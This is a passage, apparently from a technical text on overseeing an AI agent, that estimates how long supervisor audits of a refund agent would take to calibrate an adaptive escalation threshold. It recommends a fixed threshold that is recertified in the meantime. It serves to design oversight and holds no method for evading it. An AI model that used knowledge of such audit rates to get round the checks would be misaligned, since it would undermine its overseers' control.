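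The refund shop could get reliable labels by having a supervisor check a random 5% of cases within a day, including the agent's original proposal in cases the controller handed over. With 1,000 requests a week, of which the agent gets 90% right, this gives about 45 confirmed successes a week. The shop would therefore need more than five months to reach the 1,000 successes that bring the adaptive threshold's guarantee within 2.1 points. Until then, it would do better to keep a fixed threshold and recertify it with the audited cases whenever the agent, its tools or the escalation rate changes.
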